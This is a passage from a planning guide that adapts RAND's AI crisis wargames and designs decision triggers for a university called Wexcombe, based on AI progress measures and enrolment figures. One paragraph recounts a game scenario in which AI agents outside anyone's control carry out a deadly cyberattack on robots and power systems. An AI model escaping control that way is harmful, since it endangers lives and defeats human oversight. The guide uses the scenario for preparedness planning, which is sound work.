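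RAND has run many such games about AI since 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format for 10 to 16 people that needs no preparation from the players. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that is the same as today's apart from the scenario's changes. Players face the crisis in two turns, each starting with an expert's briefing. A facilitator leads the discussion and notetakers record it.

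Wexcombe could adapt the format like this:

1. *Pick a question.* The council wants to know whether it could stop its teaching building in time.
2. *Assign roles.* Twelve people take part. The finance director plays the university's lender, the head of chemistry plays the finance director, and an outsider plays the company that supplies Wexcombe's AI.
3. *Brief the players.* It is February 2028. Applications have fallen by 20 percent in a year. A company has started selling an AI-taught business degree for £2,000, and the government has cut the number of student visas. The builders expect a signed contract on Friday.
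4. *Set a timed decision.* The players have 20 minutes to decide whether to sign. They write down their decision, their reasons and the name of the person with the authority to carry it out.
5. *Inject new information.* An injection is a fact that the facilitator introduces during the game. A month has passed, exams start on Monday, and the AI supplier has gone bankrupt. Its contract promised 18 months' notice, but nobody is left to honour it. The players have 15 minutes.
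6. *Review.* The players look back at their first decision and ask what the university should have done in 2027. The notetakers list the information, people and plans that were missing.
7. *Assign the gaps.* Each gap gets a named person and a date. A different group plays the same game six months later.

The briefing is deliberately unclear about why applications fell. If visas are the cause, Wexcombe should recruit more students at home. If students are choosing AI tutors instead, recruiting at home would waste money, and Wexcombe should change its courses.

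### What RAND's players found missing

RAND ran 26 games between June 2025 and February 2026, using five scenarios. Two were about energy, one in Europe and one in Korea, and the others were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In every scenario, AI advances faster than governments can manage it, and the players propose immediate and longer-term responses. RAND's analysts recorded which issues the players struggled with, which capabilities they wanted, and which playbooks (plans written before a crisis) they thought somebody should prepare.

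Other games in the series show what such lists contain. In the one Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. RAND ran this game four times in 2025 with 50 players (17 current or former officials and 33 analysts), who played members of the committee that advises the American president on security.

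In the first turn, the players didn't know who was responsible, and their options conflicted. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war near Taiwan. If an AI had escaped, they wanted to work with China to lock down networks. They asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, backup systems for water and power, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. They also identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres.

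RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games about the economy, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also worried about taxes that depend on wages and about AI companies powerful enough to resist oversight. Its recommendations include monitoring the labour market in real time, building governments' ability to test AI without relying on developers' reports, and authorising in advance emergency spending that would start when job losses pass a threshold.

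The two sets of 26 games are different, but they may share some games because both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from the same period, some of which may also be in the other two sets. Adding the three totals together could therefore count some games more than once.

Players also struggled to agree soon enough for their decisions to be useful. In the seven games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China stirs up American anger about AI and then attacks data centres and other AI infrastructure, and players had trouble agreeing on who was responsible or what to do. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had.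 Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted more aggressive action, which meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

Wexcombe's council would feel the same temptation if it had a weekend to replace a bankrupt supplier. It could decide now which procedures it may shorten in an emergency and which it must always follow. It can also prepare help for workers who have to change jobs, which is the purpose of Wexcombe's one-year course for adults. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests that employers, philanthropies and professional bodies plan for these workers.

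### What games can show

RAND's players start after something has gone wrong, but players of Intelligence Rising, a game that a group of academics has developed since 2019, can cause the trouble themselves. They use cards and dice to play government leaders and company executives as AI develops. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports the project's warning that runaway competition will lead people to adopt unsafe technology.

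Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. They report that races between developers made the simulated world less stable, that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophes, and that companies' interests were hard to align with those of their countries. Players in RAND's economic games faced a similar problem and found no easy answer. They thought that slowing AI down could make the United States lose ground to China, while speeding it up could worsen unrest at home.

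The same designers wrote the rules for all 43 games, so the games are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the rules reward whoever builds powerful AI first, most groups will race, whatever real governments would do. To test this, someone would have to change the rewards and see whether the races stopped. RAND's results have a similar weakness. Its scenarios assume that AI has outpaced governance, so it isn't surprising that players found existing tools inadequate. Who plays also affects the results. In one of the four Los Angeles games, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior.

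Girven, who works on RAND's series, says its goal is preparedness, not prediction. By autumn 2025 the team had run 52 games with nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Wexcombe couldn't learn how likely an AI supplier is to go bankrupt however many games it played, because the facilitator decides when that happens. Games also can't show how people would behave if their own pensions were at stake.

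A game is best at exposing gaps that somebody can check afterwards. If none of the players knows who can stop a £100 million building contract, Wexcombe has that problem whether or not students ever leave its classrooms for AI tutors.

### What a trigger contains

A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that requires an institution to review or change its plan. A useful trigger has five parts: an indicator, a threshold, an owner, a deadline and an action. "We will keep an eye on applications" has only an indicator. A complete version would be: "If applications on 31 January are more than 15 percent below their average for the previous three years, the registrar must tell the council within 14 days, and nobody may sign a building contract until the council has voted."

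RAND's researchers don't entirely agree about how automatic responses should be. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to choose concrete triggers for reassessment, but warn against "trip wires" that start a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. RAND's report on the economic games, by contrast, recommends emergency spending that starts once job losses reach a set level.

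Each position makes sense for different actions. The warning is a good argument against automatically closing the accounting department when a number falls, but a weak one against delaying a contract for six weeks, since the council can sign it later if the alarm was false. Wexcombe could therefore make minor, reversible steps automatic and require a vote on everything else.

### Where RAND's two triggers stand

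Sarma and colleagues give two examples of events that should make planners revise their assumptions about AGI arriving late. One is AI completing several-week software projects without help. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The best-known measure for the first is METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Sixteen hours is two working days, while even a two-week project takes about 80 hours.

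Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would have grown from 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated the model, to 80 hours by about January 2027. METR's tests therefore couldn't show that AI had crossed this threshold even if it had. An AI that succeeds half the time might also be far too unreliable to work without supervision.

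The second trigger depends on what counts as automation. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. That is about half of RAND's threshold. But Anthropic also said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, so Anthropic had already passed the threshold under a looser definition that counts code written by AI.

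In a stricter test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. With results this mixed, a council that adopted RAND's trigger word for word could spend its whole meeting arguing about whether AI had met it.

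### Choosing indicators

METR's time horizon is useful because an outside organisation measures it in the same way for many models. It mostly concerns software, though, so it is more relevant to Wexcombe's computing degree than to its nursing degree. It also can no longer measure the newest models well.

Developers know better than anyone else how far they have automated their own research, and Sarma and colleagues consider this the indicator most relevant to sudden jumps in capability. But Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share of the work, and companies may exaggerate automation to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Wexcombe could reasonably start a discussion based on such a figure, but should look for other evidence before spending money.

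Adoption by firms is closer to what affects a university, and it is growing more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports Census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. A firm can count as an adopter whether it buys AI for every employee or uses it to write advertisements, so the council should also ask what local employers use AI for.

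Entry-level employment matters more to students. The August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, puts employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 percent below that of their peers. Part of the gap could have a cause other than AI, such as a slump in the industries that hire the most programmers. But Wexcombe's applicants might react to the gap whatever its cause.

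The university's own figures are the most relevant, but some of them change late. Suppose most courses last three years, so that Wexcombe admits about 6,000 students a year. If the number of new students suddenly halved, the students already enrolled would hide most of the damage at first:

| Year after the fall | Students | Tuition income |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 18,000 | £300 million |
| First | 15,000 | £250 million |
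| Second | 12,000 | £200 million |
| Third | 9,000 | £150 million |

A trigger set at a one-third fall in tuition revenue would go off a year after the first bad intake. Applications would have shown the problem months before that intake arrived. Applications are a noisier signal, since people can apply to several universities and attend none, but early warning is probably worth some false alarms.

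Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect indicators, because no single one is good enough. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI emerged in the late 2020s.

### How early a trigger has to be

Suppose the council wants to redesign Wexcombe's computing degree before AI can complete two-week (80-hour) software projects. It needs 18 months to consult staff, win approval and rewrite the courses. If it starts only when AI reaches that level, and AI's time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon will double 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 times before the redesign is finished, growing by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 22.6. The new degree would prepare students for AI that can do 80-hour projects, when AI could already do projects of about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

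To finish on time, the council has to start when AI is still 4.5 doublings below the level that matters. If C is that level, r is the time the council needs to respond and d is the doubling time, the trigger should be at

T = C ÷ 2^(r/d)

With C at 80 hours, the trigger should be at about 3.5 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, or about 3.6 hours, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so Wexcombe should have started around then. If it starts in January 2027, it will finish in July 2028, about 18 months late.

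The response time has to include the wait before anyone looks at the indicator. If the council checks only once a year, it may lose another 12 months.

| Time to respond | Doublings | Growth in that time | Trigger for an 80-hour level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months (18 plus a year's wait) | 7.5 | 181 times | 27 minutes |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 22.6 times | 3.5 hours |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 28 hours |
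| 2 months | 0.5 | 1.4 times | 57 hours |

The trigger for an 18-month response also depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's table put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, which would lower the trigger to 67 minutes. With the older trend of about seven months, the trigger would be 13.5 hours. On the same assumptions, a two-month response needs a trigger between about 50 and 66 hours, so a council that can act faster depends much less on getting the forecast right.

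The calculation exaggerates the danger for many decisions. Employers don't halve their hiring every time AI's time horizon doubles, and students may care more about living away from home than about the length of the programming tasks an AI can complete. Where an indicator changes by a steady amount, the council can set the trigger by adding up the change expected during the delay. If Wexcombe has to act before enrolment falls below 12,000, needs 18 months to do so and could lose 3,000 students a year, the trigger should be 16,500.

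Early triggers produce more false alarms, so the first response has to be cheap. Suppose a response costs £2 million and, if the alarm is real, avoids a £30 million loss from acting late. It is worth responding if there is more than a 1 in 15 chance that the alarm is real.

Wexcombe can also do the slow work beforehand. It could write the new computing courses in 2027, have them approved, and leave them in a drawer. The council could also let the vice-chancellor take certain steps as soon as a trigger goes off:

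- Stop anyone from signing a contract that lasts more than five years.
- Spend up to £2 million of unrestricted money.
- Add places to the one-year course for adults.
- Return marking from AI to lecturers.

The authority would last 90 days unless the council extended it. Only the council could close a department, dismiss staff or sell land, because later councils might never be able to undo those decisions.

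### Wexcombe's triggers

| Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications on 31 January | 15% below the three-year average | Registrar | 14 days | Sign no building contract until the council votes |
| Ten unpublished four-week software projects, tried on each major new AI | AI completes five | Head of computing | 14 days after release | Examine master's projects in person, under rules approved beforehand |
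| Local advertisements for junior accountants | 30% below a year earlier, for two quarters | Careers director | 30 days | Expand the one-year course from 50 places towards 500 |
| Bills before parliament | One would let AI police people without an appeal to a court | University secretary | 30 days | Send lawmakers evidence from the law school |
| Progress in AI | METR's horizon, or a successor to it, doubles less than once in 24 months, and applications stay within 5% of their 2026 level | Finance director | Next council meeting | Halve spending from the £100 million early fund, unless the council votes otherwise |

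The second row applies the formula to Wexcombe's master's projects, which take about three months, or 480 hours. The university could change how it examines them within six months, so it needs to act when AI can do projects of about 170 hours, or roughly four weeks. It has to keep its test projects private, because AI developers might otherwise train their models on them. Ten projects are too few to measure an AI's success rate precisely, but enough to distinguish an AI that fails at nearly all of them from one that finishes most.

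Only the fourth row directly addresses an AI-decisive future. Its threshold has to come early, because evidence from law lecturers won't restrain a government that already has automated police.

The last row covers when to reverse a hedge, the early fund, which spends £10 million a year on work that is most useful before anyone takes control. If progress stalls, the university may prefer to keep that money for later. The horizon should double six times in two years if it doubles every four months, and more than three times if it doubles every seven months. Fewer than one doubling in two years would be good evidence that the trend had changed.

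A stall in AI progress would not make Wexcombe safe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think a stall is unlikely, but argue that even if AI stopped improving at its 2026 level, the world would still be transformed in an unprecedented way as people put existing systems to use. This is why the row also requires applications to hold up and only halves the spending.

Progress can also seem to stall when AI reaches the ceiling of a test. If Wexcombe had relied on METR's current tasks, the horizon might have seemed to stop at 16 hours while AI kept improving. The finance director should count a stall only if the test still includes tasks that the best AI usually fails. If no outside organisation can offer such a test, the council should keep the hedge.

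### How triggers fail

People can move a threshold after an indicator crosses it. If applications fell by 16 percent, someone on Wexcombe's council would blame the new visa rules and suggest raising the threshold to 20 percent. They might be right, since thresholds are guesses. But a threshold that the council can change at the same meeting doesn't commit it to act. Wexcombe could allow changes only after the agreed action has begun, only with written reasons, and only for future years. Anthropic also gave reasons when it dropped an unconditional safety commitment in February 2026.

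Sometimes a threshold stays in place and institutions still don't act when AI crosses it. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks designed to stay difficult for years, yet policy didn't change dramatically after any single milestone.

Indicators also become outdated. A table in the same review, published in early 2026, lists ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath as tests on which AI remained well below expert level. Another chapter reports that a Google model had already scored about 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 by 20 February. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that in September Epoch AI declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated, meaning that the best AI had solved nearly all of it. Developers can also tune a model for a particular test. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking,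 and the model it released was substantially different.

An indicator can also be useless from the start, like the purchase prices in the books of Norway's State Reserve Fund. Wexcombe would make a similar mistake if it measured demand by how many places it offered instead of how many people applied. Each indicator's owner should have to say what it would have shown in a past crisis.

The last common failure is a review that can't change anything. A working group spends four months on the fall in applications, and the council notes its report without acting on it. Meanwhile, the estates office signs the building contract because nobody told it to wait. Wexcombe can prevent this by making the pause automatic, so that the council has to vote to continue building instead of voting to stop. It can also test the arrangement once a year by having the registrar send round an invented figure, clearly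 labelled as a drill, and then check whether the estates office has held the contract.
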